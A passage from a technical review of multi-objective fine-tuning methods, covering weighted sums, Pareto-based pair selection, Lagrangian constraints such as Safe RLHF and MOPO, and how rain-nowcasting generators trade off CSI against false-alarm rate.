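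The fixed-weight models also added the rewards before normalising them. That does not seem to explain the gap, because doing the same in ParetoSlider gave a similar frontier, although the results were less evenly spaced and tended towards photographs. Smoothed Tchebycheff scalarisation also gave a similar frontier, so there is little sign that the weighted sum missed a non-convex part of it. The remaining explanations are the choice of weights and the benefit of training one model on many weights at once.

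Asking for a photograph, a sketch or an even blend in the prompt scored 0.827 without any tuning for the trade-off. For this pair of styles, changing the prompt was therefore enough to gain most of ParetoSlider's advantage over the fixed-weight models. Prompting did much worse on image editing, where the fixed-weight models came closer to ParetoSlider and four of the five contributed to their frontier.

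### Choosing pairs from the frontier

Lee and colleagues' method, CaPO, selects training pairs without weighting the rewards. It generates several images for a prompt and converts each image's rewards to a common scale, the average probability that the image would beat the others on that reward. Preferred images come from the upper frontier, which contains the images that no other image beats, and dispreferred ones come from the lower frontier, at the opposite end.

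CaPO's selection differs from choosing the image with the highest weighted sum. Suppose four images score (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.1) on the common scale. The third image never has the highest weighted sum, but CaPO can select it as a preferred image, with the fourth as its dispreferred partner. Training can therefore reinforce balanced images even when they don't have the highest weighted sum.

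CaPO uses the frontier to choose which images the generator learns from, but its loss still uses a weighted sum. It trains the generator so that the difference in implicit reward between two images (the log-ratio in DPO, multiplied by β) matches the difference in their average rewards, with every reward weighted equally. That difference sets how strongly the generator should prefer one image to the other.

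In published results, CaPO modestly improved Stable Diffusion 3 Medium on all three training rewards. The text-matching score rose from 0.908 to 0.914, the predicted human preference score from 13.39 to 13.58, and the aesthetic score from 5.79 to 5.94. GenEval, which was not a training reward, rose from 0.68 to 0.71. When Lee and colleagues tuned another generator, SDXL, on aesthetics alone, its images beat the original's on aesthetics 83.1% of the time but on matching the text only 49.6% of the time. Using several rewards can avoid such a one-sided result, but it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement comes from frontier selection and how much from the common scale, which would also help a weighted sum.

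### What "Pareto stationary" guarantees

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, let the training data set the weights at each step. Their method, PAMA, starts from the shortest-average calculation that MGDA and MARBLE use to combine conflicting gradients. Doing that calculation for a language model means comparing gradients with billions of entries, so PAMA replaces each gradient with a single number, the output's advantage on that objective. It chooses non-negative weights c₁, c₂ and so on, which add up to one, to minimise

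(c₁A₁ + c₂A₂ + …)²

The best combined advantage is the number closest to zero in the range from the smallest advantage to the largest. This is the smallest advantage if all are positive, and zero if some are positive and others negative. PAMA first sets negative advantages to zero, so its result is always the smallest of the resulting values. For an output with advantages of 0.6 and 0.2, this gives 0.2, while an equally weighted sum would give 0.4.

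When applied to each output separately, the rule reinforces only outputs that are better than expected on every objective. This can stop training too early. In the three-output example, both metrics average 0.467 before tuning, and each output is below average on at least one of them. The combined advantage is therefore zero for all three, so the generator does not change. An equally weighted sum without clipping would instead shift probability from the compromise to the two extremes, raising both averages to 0.5.

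He and Maghsudi prove that, with smooth losses, bounded rewards and a small enough learning rate, PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point. This is another name for a Pareto critical point, described earlier, where some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero. They note that a model on the frontier must be at such a point, but that being at one doesn't guarantee it is on the frontier. Their summary nonetheless makes the stronger claim that no objective can improve there without another getting worse. The losses in the theorem are also the ones with negative advantages removed.

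The guarantee also doesn't ensure balance between the objectives. A model that maximizes one objective is Pareto stationary however badly it does on the others, because putting all the weight on that objective, whose gradient is zero, satisfies the definition. Plain weighted training has the same guarantee wherever it converges, since the gradient of the weighted sum is zero there. The theorem is therefore no reason to prefer PAMA to its baseline. Any such reason has to come from experiments and from PAMA's low computing requirements, which allowed the researchers to tune a model with 7 billion parameters on one graphics card.

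The tests of PAMA used GPT-2, GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B, with rewards such as harmlessness, humour, positive sentiment and length. On film reviews written by the smallest model, PAMA reached higher sentiment and length rewards than a fixed weighted sum over eight trials. A version of MGDA did no better than the weighted sum. Sentiment and length have no obvious conflict, since a long review can be as positive as a short one. Because PAMA scored higher on both, the weighted-sum runs had either not maximised their target or stayed closer to the reference model. Different weights, a longer run or a weaker KL penalty might have closed the gap.

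## Do constraints protect a metric better than weights?

A weighted sum sets no required level for either metric. A developer who chooses weights of 0.6 and 0.4 learns only after tuning how many false alarms they produce. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit for one metric, such as at most 80 false alarms, and tuning improves the other metric as far as that limit allows. This may protect the first metric less than it seems to, because developers usually enforce a limit by having training search for a suitable weight.

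### How a limit becomes a weight

Suppose a map has 1,000 cells whose chances of rain are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so that rain falls on about 500 of them. The forecaster wants as many hits (H) as possible with at most 80 false alarms (F). The Lagrangian puts both aims into one expression:

H − λ(F − 80)

The number λ, called the multiplier, is the price of a false alarm and cannot be negative. The forecaster finds the forecast that maximises this expression for the current λ, counts its false alarms and adjusts the price:

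new λ = λ + η(F − 80), or zero if that is negative

where η is a step size. The price rises while there are too many false alarms and falls when there are fewer than the limit allows.

For a fixed λ, the 80 only adds a constant. Hits and misses always add up to the number of rainy cells, so the best forecast has the lowest M + λF. Yu and colleagues derived the same weighted count of errors for CSI and FAR, with κ in place of λ. The forecaster should therefore mark every cell whose chance of rain is above λ/(1 + λ). The table shows average counts for a run that starts at λ = 1 with a step size of 0.01.

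| Round | Multiplier | Marks cells above | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 50.0% | 375 | 125.0 |
| 2 | 1.450 | 59.2% | 325 | 83.3 |
| 3 | 1.483 | 59.7% | 322 | 81.1 |
| 4 | 1.494 | 59.9% | 321 | 80.4 |
| Final | 1.500 | 60.0% | 320 | 80.0 |

The first forecast exceeds the limit by 45 false alarms, so the multiplier rises by 0.45. Later corrections get smaller as the forecast approaches the limit. Fully retraining a generator for every value of λ would take too much compute, so in practice training alternates between a few tuning steps and an update of the multiplier.

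A forecaster who had fixed the weight of a false alarm at 1.5 from the start would have produced the same final forecast. Here the constraint only finds the weight that matches the limit, so it reaches no better combination of hits and false alarms than weights can. If the limit is loose enough that the forecaster would meet it anyway, the multiplier falls to zero and false alarms stop counting against the forecast, so a constraint protects a metric without improving it further.

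A weight and a limit can lead to different forecasts when conditions change. Suppose the next map has 2,000 such cells. With a weight of 1.5, the forecaster again marks cells above 60%, and false alarms double to 160. With a limit of 80 false alarms, the multiplier rises to 2.54 and the forecaster marks only cells above 72%. The weight gives the better forecast if every false alarm sends out a repair crew at a fixed price, but the limit is better if there are only 80 crews.

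A limit on FAR can work the same way, because a FAR of at most 0.20 means at most one false alarm for every four hits. In the example, this limit leads to the same forecast, with 320 hits and 80 false alarms. The limit also avoids the degenerate optimum of tuning on FAR alone, since a forecaster gains nothing by marking fewer cells once the limit is met.

### Finding the right weight by hand

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints for any non-negotiable requirement, partly for practical reasons. They trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried the same 20 numbers, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for updating the constraint's multiplier. None of the weights came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest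 left the average at 54% or below, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. Fifteen of the 20 step sizes reached the target. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest weight, which overshot.

They acknowledge that a finer search, between weights of 1 and 2.15, might have found a suitable weight. The ten-point gap in accuracy therefore reflects a coarse search and does not show that weighted sums cannot do as well. But searching takes a lot of compute when every trial is a full training run. In another example, a developer who wanted to remove half of a network's parameters needed seven runs to find the right weight, while a constrained method can do it in one. The multiplier updates added only 2% to 5% to the training time.

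A weight that is too large can also hinder training on the main objective. *Universal Image Restoration via Internalized Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that strong fixed penalties interfered with learning to restore images, and that multipliers adjusted during training reduced the interference.

Ramirez and colleagues also argue that constraints make developers more accountable. Lowering the weight on safety looks like routine tuning, even if it makes the model less safe, but raising a stated limit on unsafe responses is a visible change that others can question. The researchers recommend weights for soft preferences, where no particular level matters.

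Ramirez and colleagues' strongest mathematical point is that when a frontier has a dent, no weight gives a desired result that lies inside it. In their example, they minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below a limit, with x between zero and a right angle. With a limit of 0.6, the lowest possible cosine is 0.8, and the multiplier there is 0.75. But with a fixed weight of 0.75, the weighted sum at this point is 1.25, the worst value in the range, compared with 1 and 0.75 at the two ends. The plain multiplier update also fails here, and they found the solution only after damping the updates.

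Multipliers can fail to settle on easier problems too. With a step size of 0.04 in the rain example, the multiplier jumps between about 1.0 and 2.8, and false alarms alternate between about 125 and 35. False alarms average close to 80 over the rounds, but no single forecast produces a number near that. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a thesis on constrained reinforcement learning, notes that Lagrangian methods often oscillate or enforce their constraints weakly. So with a constraint, the developer doesn't have to search for a weight, but still has to tune the search procedure, including its step size.

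### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced constrained tuning for language models. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is reward tuning with a reward model trained on human judgements.) Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or harmful. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model classifies an answer as harmful if it gives the answer a cost above zero.

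Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. A model can meet this limit and still fail seriously on some answers. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. The costs are also estimates from cost models, which classified between 85% and 96% of answers correctly in the three rounds of training.

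The multiplier works much as it does in the rain example. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, describes a similar procedure that updates the logarithm of the multiplier, λ, so that λ stays positive. Training then divides the helpfulness and cost terms by 1 + λ. When λ is 1.5, helpfulness has a weight of 0.4 and low cost has a weight of 0.6, and these weights change during training.

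Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. On their evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model much more helpful, by 364 Elo points. However, each round used new human comparisons, and the later rounds added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. This new data may account for much of the improvement.

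A more direct test, with GPT-4 judging the answers, compared the constraint with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the goals better, but the gains were still smaller than with the constraint. In theory, a weight equal to the final multiplier should do as well as the constraint, if training runs long enough to find the best model for that weight. Perhaps the seven weights were too far apart, or a changing weight gives better results when training stops early. Tuning again with the weight fixed at the final multiplier would help distinguish these explanations.

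Not all later work keeps the adaptive multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), for example, uses a fixed penalty instead.

### Limits on preferences

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed MOPO, which applies limits to preference tuning. They point out that a user can hardly know what a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness and 0.4 on safety will mean in practice. MOPO maximises the probability that the model's answers beat a set of comparison answers on a primary objective, minus a KL penalty, while keeping the probability of winning on each other objective above a threshold. For instance, a developer could require the model's answers to be more harmless in at least 60% of comparisons. The optimal model again has the closed form of a weighted sum, with the multipliers as the weights on the other objectives.

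Agnihotri and colleagues also address estimation error, which affects limits more than the primary objective. Training estimates every win rate from a finite set of comparisons. A biased estimate of the primary objective does little harm as long as better answers still rank higher. But a limit depends on the actual value, so if the estimate is 61% and the truth is 57%, a model can violate a lower limit of 60% while appearing to meet it. MOPO therefore reweights the data, within a fixed KL distance, to make the estimated win rate for each limited objective as low as possible, and applies the limit to that estimate.

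In practice, developers don't know which thresholds are achievable, so MOPO's practical version regularly resets each threshold to a fraction of the value that a recent version of the model reached. This gives up part of the advantage of a limit, because it restricts how quickly a metric can fall but not how far it can fall over many resets. With a fraction of 0.9, a win rate of 60% leads to a threshold of 54%. If the model fell to its threshold every time, the threshold would be 35% after five resets.

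Agnihotri and colleagues tuned Zephyr-7B for three objectives and scored its answers to 2,000 test prompts with separate reward models. MODPO tunes a model on a weighted sum of the objectives, and PARM is a single model that takes the weights as input.

| Method | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tuning on helpfulness alone | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
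| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

MOPO beat the weighted sum on all three objectives. It was more helpful and more humorous than PARM but less harmless. These scores measure the overall balance and do not show whether the thresholds held. In a separate experiment that limited answer length, the average length stayed within the required range in every case, but individual answers could still be too long or too short.

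### Whether limits hold on new prompts

A model that meets a limit on its training prompts may break it on others. Ramirez and colleagues accept this objection to constraints but note that requirements enforced through weights may not hold on new data either.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test to Safe RLHF. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts before training. It then tunes the model under a stricter limit on harmfulness than the final one, to leave a margin for error. After tuning, it scores the harmfulness of the model's answers to the reserved prompts and calculates an upper confidence bound on the average. If this bound is above the final limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

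Suppose the limit is zero, and the tuned model's answers to 100 reserved prompts have an average cost of −0.10 with a standard deviation of 1. The upper bound at 95% confidence is

−0.10 + 1.66 × 1/√100 = 0.066

so the model fails, although its measured average is below the limit. With the same results on 400 prompts, the bound would be −0.018 and the model would pass. Under the assumptions of the test, the method returns a model that breaks the limit at most 5% of the time.

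Chittepu and colleagues tuned three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that the method produced safe models with high probability. The guarantee covers only the average cost, as the cost model measures it, on prompts from the same source as the reserved ones, so it doesn't cover users who deliberately look for weaknesses. The test doesn't depend on how the model was tuned, so a developer could apply it to a single model tuned with fixed weights and get the same guarantee. The result therefore supports testing on reserved data more than training with constraints. Trying 20 weights and keeping whichever model passes would weaken the guarantee, because one might pass by luck.

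Other successors to Safe RLHF change what the limit covers or when it applies. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates its answer.

*Every Sample Counts* (Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro, 2026) goes further and sets a limit for every training example. In its safety task, the model must refuse each harmful prompt with at least a certain probability and each harmless prompt with at most a certain probability, while staying close to a helpful model. The limit on harmless prompts targets the over-refusal that ordinary safety tuning can cause. Each example has its own multiplier, so a prompt gains weight when the model keeps missing its limit, even if the model does well on average.

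Some of these limits may be impossible to meet, for example because an annotator mislabelled a prompt. Hounie and colleagues therefore let each limit loosen, with a penalty proportional to the square of the change, so one large exception is penalized more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. On three tasks with small language models, this reduced the worst violations and mostly preserved performance. A new prompt has no multiplier of its own, so its limit holds only if what the model learned in training carries over to that prompt.

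### SynCast's preference pairs

Xu and colleagues designed SynCast to improve both CSI and FAR. Its method, Diffusion-SPO, first tunes the model to reduce false alarms, then tunes it to raise CSI under a constraint meant to keep FAR low.

Both stages use pairs that combine single frames from different forecasts of the same weather. Choosing whole forecasts would miss cases where one forecast is best after 30 minutes and another after two hours. On SEVIR, the American storm data, Xu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing pairs.

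| Pairs used for tuning | FAR (lower is better) | CSI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.526 | 0.242 |
| Whole forecasts that rank high or low on both metrics | 0.517 | 0.249 |
| Best and worst whole forecasts for each metric | 0.510 | 0.249 |
| Best and worst frames for each metric | 0.505 | 0.251 |

Tuning on pairs in which one forecast is better on both metrics should avoid a conflict, and it did improve both scores, but such pairs were scarce. The preferred forecast had to be among the top two on both metrics and the other among the bottom two on both. Xu and colleagues attribute the scarcity to the conflict between CSI and FAR, but the strict rule must also contribute. With six candidate forecasts per input, only about 41% of inputs would supply a pair even if the two rankings were unrelated.

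A sequence that combines frames from several forecasts may contain rain that jumps from place to place, and neither CSI nor FAR measures whether the movement is plausible.

### The constraint in SynCast's second stage

Xu and colleagues tune on FAR first because tuning on CSI enlarges the predicted rain areas, which sharply raises FAR. The first stage is ordinary DPO on the FAR pairs. They write the second stage as a constrained problem, in which the generator should satisfy the CSI preferences as well as possible while staying within a certain KL distance of the first-stage generator and keeping its FAR reward at or above a threshold. This reward is DPO's implicit reward, which measures how much more likely the first stage made a forecast.

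The loss they minimise replaces both thresholds with coefficients, β for the KL distance and α for the FAR reward. They don't update a multiplier based on whether FAR is still good enough, so the second stage uses a fixed weight even though it was derived from a constrained problem.

For each CSI pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(β × D₂ − m), with m = αβ × D₁

D₁ is how much the first stage raised the log-probability of the preferred forecast relative to the other, and D₂ is the same quantity for the second stage. The term m acts as a margin that D₂ has to overcome. It is positive if the first stage also favoured the forecast with the better CSI, and negative if the first stage favoured the other.

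At the start of the second stage, D₂ is zero, and the strength of the push towards the preferred forecast is proportional to σ(m). This is 0.73 if the two stages agree and m is 1, 0.50 if the first stage had no preference and m is 0, and 0.27 if the stages disagree and m is −1. A pair on which the metrics agree therefore pushes the generator almost three times as strongly as one on which they disagree. But the push is always towards the forecast with the better CSI, even when this would undo the first stage's work.

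### How much the constraint added

With the full method, SynCast's FAR on SEVIR fell 4.0%, from 0.526 to 0.505, and its CSI rose 3.7%, from 0.242 to 0.251. To test the constraint, Xu and colleagues also ran both stages with ordinary DPO.

| Data | Metric | Before tuning | Two stages, no constraint | Two stages with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVIR | FAR | 0.526 | 0.511 | 0.505 |
| SEVIR | CSI | 0.242 | 0.251 | 0.251 |
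| MeteoNet | FAR | 0.467 | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| MeteoNet | CSI | 0.236 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| HKO-7 | FAR | 0.495 | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| HKO-7 | CSI | 0.242 | 0.245 | 0.251 |

On SEVIR, two-stage tuning without the constraint produced all of the gain in CSI and about 70% of the improvement in FAR. Adding the constraint lowered FAR by a further 0.006. On HKO-7, the constraint made no difference to FAR, the metric it was meant to protect, but CSI rose by an extra 0.006. The constrained version was never worse, but differences this small could be due to chance, and the table doesn't show how much results varied across repeated runs.

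Tuning in sequence may have worked without the constraint because DPO includes a KL penalty for moving away from its reference model. If the second stage uses the FAR-tuned generator as that reference, the penalty discourages large changes to what the first stage learned. The second stage was also short, since all of the preference tuning took only 100 to 300 steps. The experiments do not include the reverse order, with CSI first, so it is unclear how much the order contributed.

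Xu and colleagues also applied the full method to other generators, and other authors have since tested it (see the next section). The table shows the scores on SEVIR.

| Generator | FAR before | FAR after | CSI before | CSI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreDiff | 0.590 | 0.577 | 0.248 | 0.258 |
| Flow-matching version of SynCast | 0.606 | 0.587 | 0.238 | 0.245 |
| DiffCast | 0.601 | 0.570 | 0.235 | 0.229 |

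PreDiff and the flow-matching version improved on both metrics. (The paper reports a 5.31% reduction in FAR for PreDiff, but the reduction calculated from the scores is 2.2%.) DiffCast's FAR fell by 5.2%, the largest improvement of any generator in the study, but its CSI also fell, by 2.6%. When the researchers averaged the maps over blocks of 16 by 16 cells, which reduces the effect of small position errors, DiffCast's CSI fell by 6.4% and PreDiff's by 3.9%. On the French and Hong Kong data, DiffCast improved slightly on both metrics.

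Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to how much the generators' samples vary. DiffCast predicts the overall movement of the rain with a deterministic model and adds random detail, so its forecasts for the same input resemble each other. The best and worst frames are therefore close in quality and provide a weaker training signal. This similarity can explain a small gain in CSI but not a loss. More likely, the first stage lowered CSI, as tuning on FAR alone usually does, and the second stage did not fully restore it.

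SynCast's constraint would not have prevented this, because it protects only FAR. A developer who wanted both metrics to improve would also have to require a CSI of at least 0.235, DiffCast's score before tuning, and let a multiplier rise while the generator fell short. If no version of the generator could meet both the CSI and FAR limits, the multiplier would keep growing. Ramirez and colleagues consider this a useful warning that a requirement may be impossible to meet.

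## Can both metrics improve, and does a third one pay?

SynCast improved CSI and FAR together on most of the generators its developers tried, but the gains were small. Other researchers have since tuned rain generators with different targets. Their results are a good test of the three explanations because a program, rather than a learned model of human preferences, scores each forecast against the rain that fell, so tuning cannot exploit such a model's mistakes. The scores can still leave out something forecasters need, such as variety among the forecasts sampled for the same weather.

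### NowcastDiT's reward

A diffusion model settles the layout of the rain in its early denoising steps and fills in detail later. Xu and colleagues therefore gave NowcastDiT two rewards, both calculated on the finished forecast:

early reward = 0.5 × CSI for lighter rain + 0.5 × SSIM

late reward = 0.1 × CSI for heavy rain − 0.9 × LPIPS

SSIM measures how similar two images are in local structure, and higher is better. The reward for each step mixes the two formulas, shifting from the first to the second as the noise disappears. GRPO then compares 16 forecasts of the same weather.

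Neither formula includes FAR. CSI penalises false alarms, but the early reward uses a lenient version that divides the map into blocks of 4 by 4 cells and counts a block as rainy if any of its cells is. Suppose rain falls on 4 cells of a block and the forecast predicts rain in all 16. Counted by cell, that is 4 hits and 12 false alarms, but counted by block it is one hit and no false alarms, so this part of the reward doesn't discourage the extra rain.

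Xu and colleagues tested the tuning with and without guidance, a sampling technique that exaggerates the influence of the past radar images on the forecast. The table shows their results on SEVIR.

| Version | CSI | CSI, heaviest rain | LPIPS (lower is better) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.293 | 0.056 | 0.154 | 0.704 |
| Reward tuning | 0.311 | 0.059 | 0.158 | 0.716 |
| Guidance | 0.320 | 0.075 | 0.149 | 0.710 |
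| Both | 0.324 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 0.720 |

Guidance raised CSI more than tuning did and required no further training. Tuning alone slightly worsened LPIPS, even though LPIPS had a large coefficient in the reward. With guidance, tuning slightly improved CSI, LPIPS and SSIM. The paper does not report FAR or the hit rate, so it is unclear whether CSI rose from placing the rain more accurately or from predicting more rain.

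### A reward that limits the amount of rain

In *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion*, Sener, Avati and colleagues (2026) rewarded the placement and amount of rain separately. Their system, FitzRoy, forecasts rain over the continental United States up to 24 hours ahead. It builds each map from a vocabulary of 16,384 small patterns, filling in an empty grid over several steps.

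One part of the reward is the fractions skill score, which compares the share of rainy cells in each neighbourhood, here 25 km across:

score = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(f² + o²)

where f is the share of the neighbourhood with forecast rain, o is the share with observed rain, and the sums run over all neighbourhoods. Suppose a neighbourhood has rain in 40% of its cells and the forecast puts the same amount of rain in the wrong cells. Its CSI is zero, but its fractions skill score is 1. A forecast of no rain scores 0, and one that covers 80% of the cells scores 0.8. The score thus tolerates small errors of position, which cell-by-cell metrics penalise twice, as a miss and as a false alarm.

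The other part is frequency bias, the number of forecast events divided by the number of real ones, which is ideally 1. Controlling it largely removes the conflict between CSI and FAR. If the forecaster marks as many cells as there are rainy ones, every additional hit replaces a false alarm. With 100 rainy cells and 100 marked ones, going from 55 hits to 65 raises CSI from 0.379 to 0.481 and lowers FAR from 0.45 to 0.35. The same holds at any fixed frequency bias. The wide and narrow forecasts in the first section each did better on one metric and worse on the other because they marked different numbers of cells.

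Sener and colleagues sampled several forecasts for each input and reinforced those that scored better than the others. They added a KL penalty and a second penalty that kept the observed map likely under the model. Reward tuning improved skill more than any other component they tested. The gains in CSI and the fractions skill score lasted through all 24 hours and were largest for heavy rain. The gains also held at rain intensities and neighbourhood sizes that the reward did not include, so the tuning had not merely exploited the cut-offs in the reward.

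The paper does not report FAR either, but frequency bias was low with and without tuning. If CSI rises while the number of marked cells stays about the same, FAR must fall. FitzRoy is therefore indirect evidence that both metrics can improve, and that the generator was inside the frontier before tuning.

Sener and colleagues found no loss of realism. The tuned maps had nearly the same power spectrum as before, meaning that rain varied about as much at each spatial scale. Blurring would show up in the power spectrum, but the spectrum would not change much if the generator returned the same sharp map every time. The paper's realism tests do not measure how much the samples for one forecast differ. Variety may matter less for FitzRoy than for other systems, because its rain probabilities come from a separate component that the reward tuning does not change.

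### AlignPre's weighted-error loss

AlignPre's training loss directly balances misses against false alarms. As derived earlier, CSI and FAR each improve when a weighted count of errors, M + κF, falls. The weight κ on false alarms is larger for FAR than for CSI, and Yu and colleagues chose weights between the two. Any forecast that lowers a count weighted this way improves at least one of the metrics, and any forecast that improves both lowers the count.

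In the rain example from the first section, κ is 0.375 for CSI and 1 for FAR. With an intermediate weight of 0.7, the weighted error is 82 for the original forecast, 83 for the wide one and 81.2 for the narrow one, so merely marking more or fewer cells barely changes it. The skilful forecast has a weighted error of 60, so training pushes the model strongly towards it, if the model can produce it.

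A count of errors is hard to train on directly. A small change in the forecast intensity usually leaves a cell on the same side of the threshold, so the count does not change and its gradient is zero. Yu and colleagues replace the yes-or-no decision with a gradual one:

s = σ((x − τ)/T)

Here x is the forecast intensity, τ is the threshold, T sets how gradual the change is, and σ is the same function as in DPO's loss. A rainy cell adds (1 − s)² to the loss, and a dry cell adds κs². SEVIR records intensity on a scale from 0 to 255, and T is 10. At a threshold of 133, a forecast of 123 for a rainy cell gives an s of 0.27 and a penalty of 0.53. Raising the forecast to 143 cuts the penalty to 0.07. The penalty changes fastest when a forecast is just on the wrong side of the threshold, and it changes slowly when the forecast is already right.

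The CSI weight equals the reference model's CSI, which is close to zero for the heaviest rain, so false alarms there would carry almost no penalty. Yu and colleagues therefore rescale the weights at each intensity so that the largest is about 1, and keep each weight between its CSI and FAR values. They also divide each group's errors by the number of cells with observed or wrongly forecast rain, because light rain covers far more cells and would otherwise dominate.

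Their tuning method, skill-aligned post-training (SAPT), uses one sampled forecast per input. Its standard form runs the first nine of ten denoising steps, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss at the last step. This loss provides a separate correction for every cell, whereas GRPO gives the whole forecast a single score.

### The anchor to the reference model

The second part of SAPT's loss is an anchor. At the last step, the tuned model and the frozen reference model start from the same nearly finished map, and the anchor penalises the squared difference between their outputs. Yu and colleagues derive the anchor from the KL penalty. If both models added a little random noise to the last step, the KL divergence between their outputs would be proportional to this squared difference.

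The anchor also preserves variety. Different starting noise leads to different nearly finished maps, which the reference model completes in different ways. A tuned model that stays close to each of these outputs cannot return the same map every time.

On three radar data sets, with guidance in use before and after tuning, SAPT raised CSI by 0.012 to 0.037 and lowered FAR by 0.043 to 0.067. Guidance alone had raised CSI but worsened FAR, so it does not fully explain SAPT's improvement in both. LPIPS changed by at most 0.005, but CRPS, a score for whole ensembles, became slightly worse on all three data sets.

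### Three generators and three tuning methods

Yu and colleagues then compared SAPT with SynCast's two-stage preference tuning and with GRPO using NowcastDiT's reward. They applied each method to their own generator, to NowcastDiT and to FlowCast. For this comparison, SAPT trained through all ten denoising steps and anchored each one. The table shows the results on SEVIR. The untuned versions of their own generator and NowcastDiT use guidance, while FlowCast ran without it throughout.

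| Generator | Tuning | Hit rate | CSI | FAR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignPre | None | 0.390 | 0.305 | 0.564 | 0.184 |
| | Two-stage | 0.377 | 0.304 | 0.531 | 0.196 |
| | GRPO | 0.494 | 0.316 | 0.619 | 0.169 |
| | SAPT | 0.418 | 0.327 | 0.529 | 0.191 |
| NowcastDiT | None | 0.438 | 0.301 | 0.619 | 0.158 |
| | Two-stage | 0.427 | 0.320 | 0.563 | 0.259 |
| | GRPO | 0.503 | 0.300 | 0.647 | 0.155 |
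| | SAPT | 0.443 | 0.322 | 0.575 | 0.172 |
| FlowCast | None | 0.360 | 0.290 | 0.560 | 0.158 |
| | Two-stage | 0.355 | 0.298 | 0.509 | 0.215 |
| | GRPO | 0.453 | 0.316 | 0.597 | 0.150 |
| | SAPT | 0.388 | 0.319 | 0.503 | 0.187 |

GRPO made all three generators forecast more rain, which raised both the hit rate and FAR, as with the wide forecast. On NowcastDiT, the extra false alarms cancelled the CSI gain from the extra hits. LPIPS, which was part of the reward, improved on all three.

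SynCast improved both CSI and FAR on NowcastDiT and FlowCast, and on AlignPre it improved FAR with almost no change in CSI. But LPIPS worsened in all three cases, most on NowcastDiT, where it rose from 0.158 to 0.259. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the preference pairs, which often favoured smooth forecasts, such as the blurred average that SynCast includes among its candidates.

SAPT improved CSI, FAR and the hit rate on all three generators. The generators were therefore inside the frontier for CSI and FAR, so a conflict between those metrics cannot explain why GRPO worsened FAR. LPIPS still got worse, by 0.008 on AlignPre, 0.014 on NowcastDiT and 0.029 on FlowCast, but less than with SynCast's method in each case.

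Yu and colleagues also ran only the first stage of SynCast's method, which tunes just for low FAR. On a validation set, FAR fell to 0.119, but LPIPS rose to 0.343 and CSI fell to 0.185, compared with about 0.365 with SAPT. Tuning on FAR alone pushed the generator towards the degenerate optimum described earlier. For the two-stage runs in the table, the researchers avoided this by starting the second stage from an earlier saved version, chosen partly for its image quality.

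### How far to trust the comparison

SAPT's developers produced these results and had more reason to refine their own method than competing methods. They chose which saved versions to compare using a weighted error from their own framework. They also had to rebuild NowcastDiT from its published description because its training code is not public.

Yu and colleagues' rebuilt NowcastDiT has a CSI of 0.300 after GRPO, compared with 0.324 in the original paper. The rebuild is not necessarily at fault, because other models that both papers tested also score 0.02 to 0.03 lower in Yu and colleagues' evaluation, including SimVP (0.267 compared with 0.295) and DiffCast (0.271 compared with 0.298). The two groups probably processed the data or calculated the scores differently, so their absolute values are not comparable. GRPO also slightly raised the guided NowcastDiT's CSI in the original experiments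 but slightly lowered it in Yu and colleagues' experiments.

SynCast's method may have been at a disadvantage. Its developers tuned for 100 to 300 steps in total, whereas Yu and colleagues used 1,000 updates for the first stage and 360 for the second. The longer tuning may have caused some of the blurring. Still, Yu and colleagues ran every combination of generator and method three times, and the direction of the changes in FAR was the same on all three generators.

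### Changing only the reward

The best evidence about the tuning procedure is an experiment by Yu and colleagues. They kept GRPO and the AlignPre generator but replaced NowcastDiT's reward with their own weighted count of errors.

| Tuning | CSI | FAR | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.305 | 0.564 | 0.184 | 0.695 |
| GRPO, NowcastDiT's reward | 0.316 | 0.619 | 0.169 | 0.614 |
| GRPO, weighted errors | 0.327 | 0.501 | 0.256 | 0.637 |
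| SAPT | 0.327 | 0.529 | 0.191 | 0.704 |

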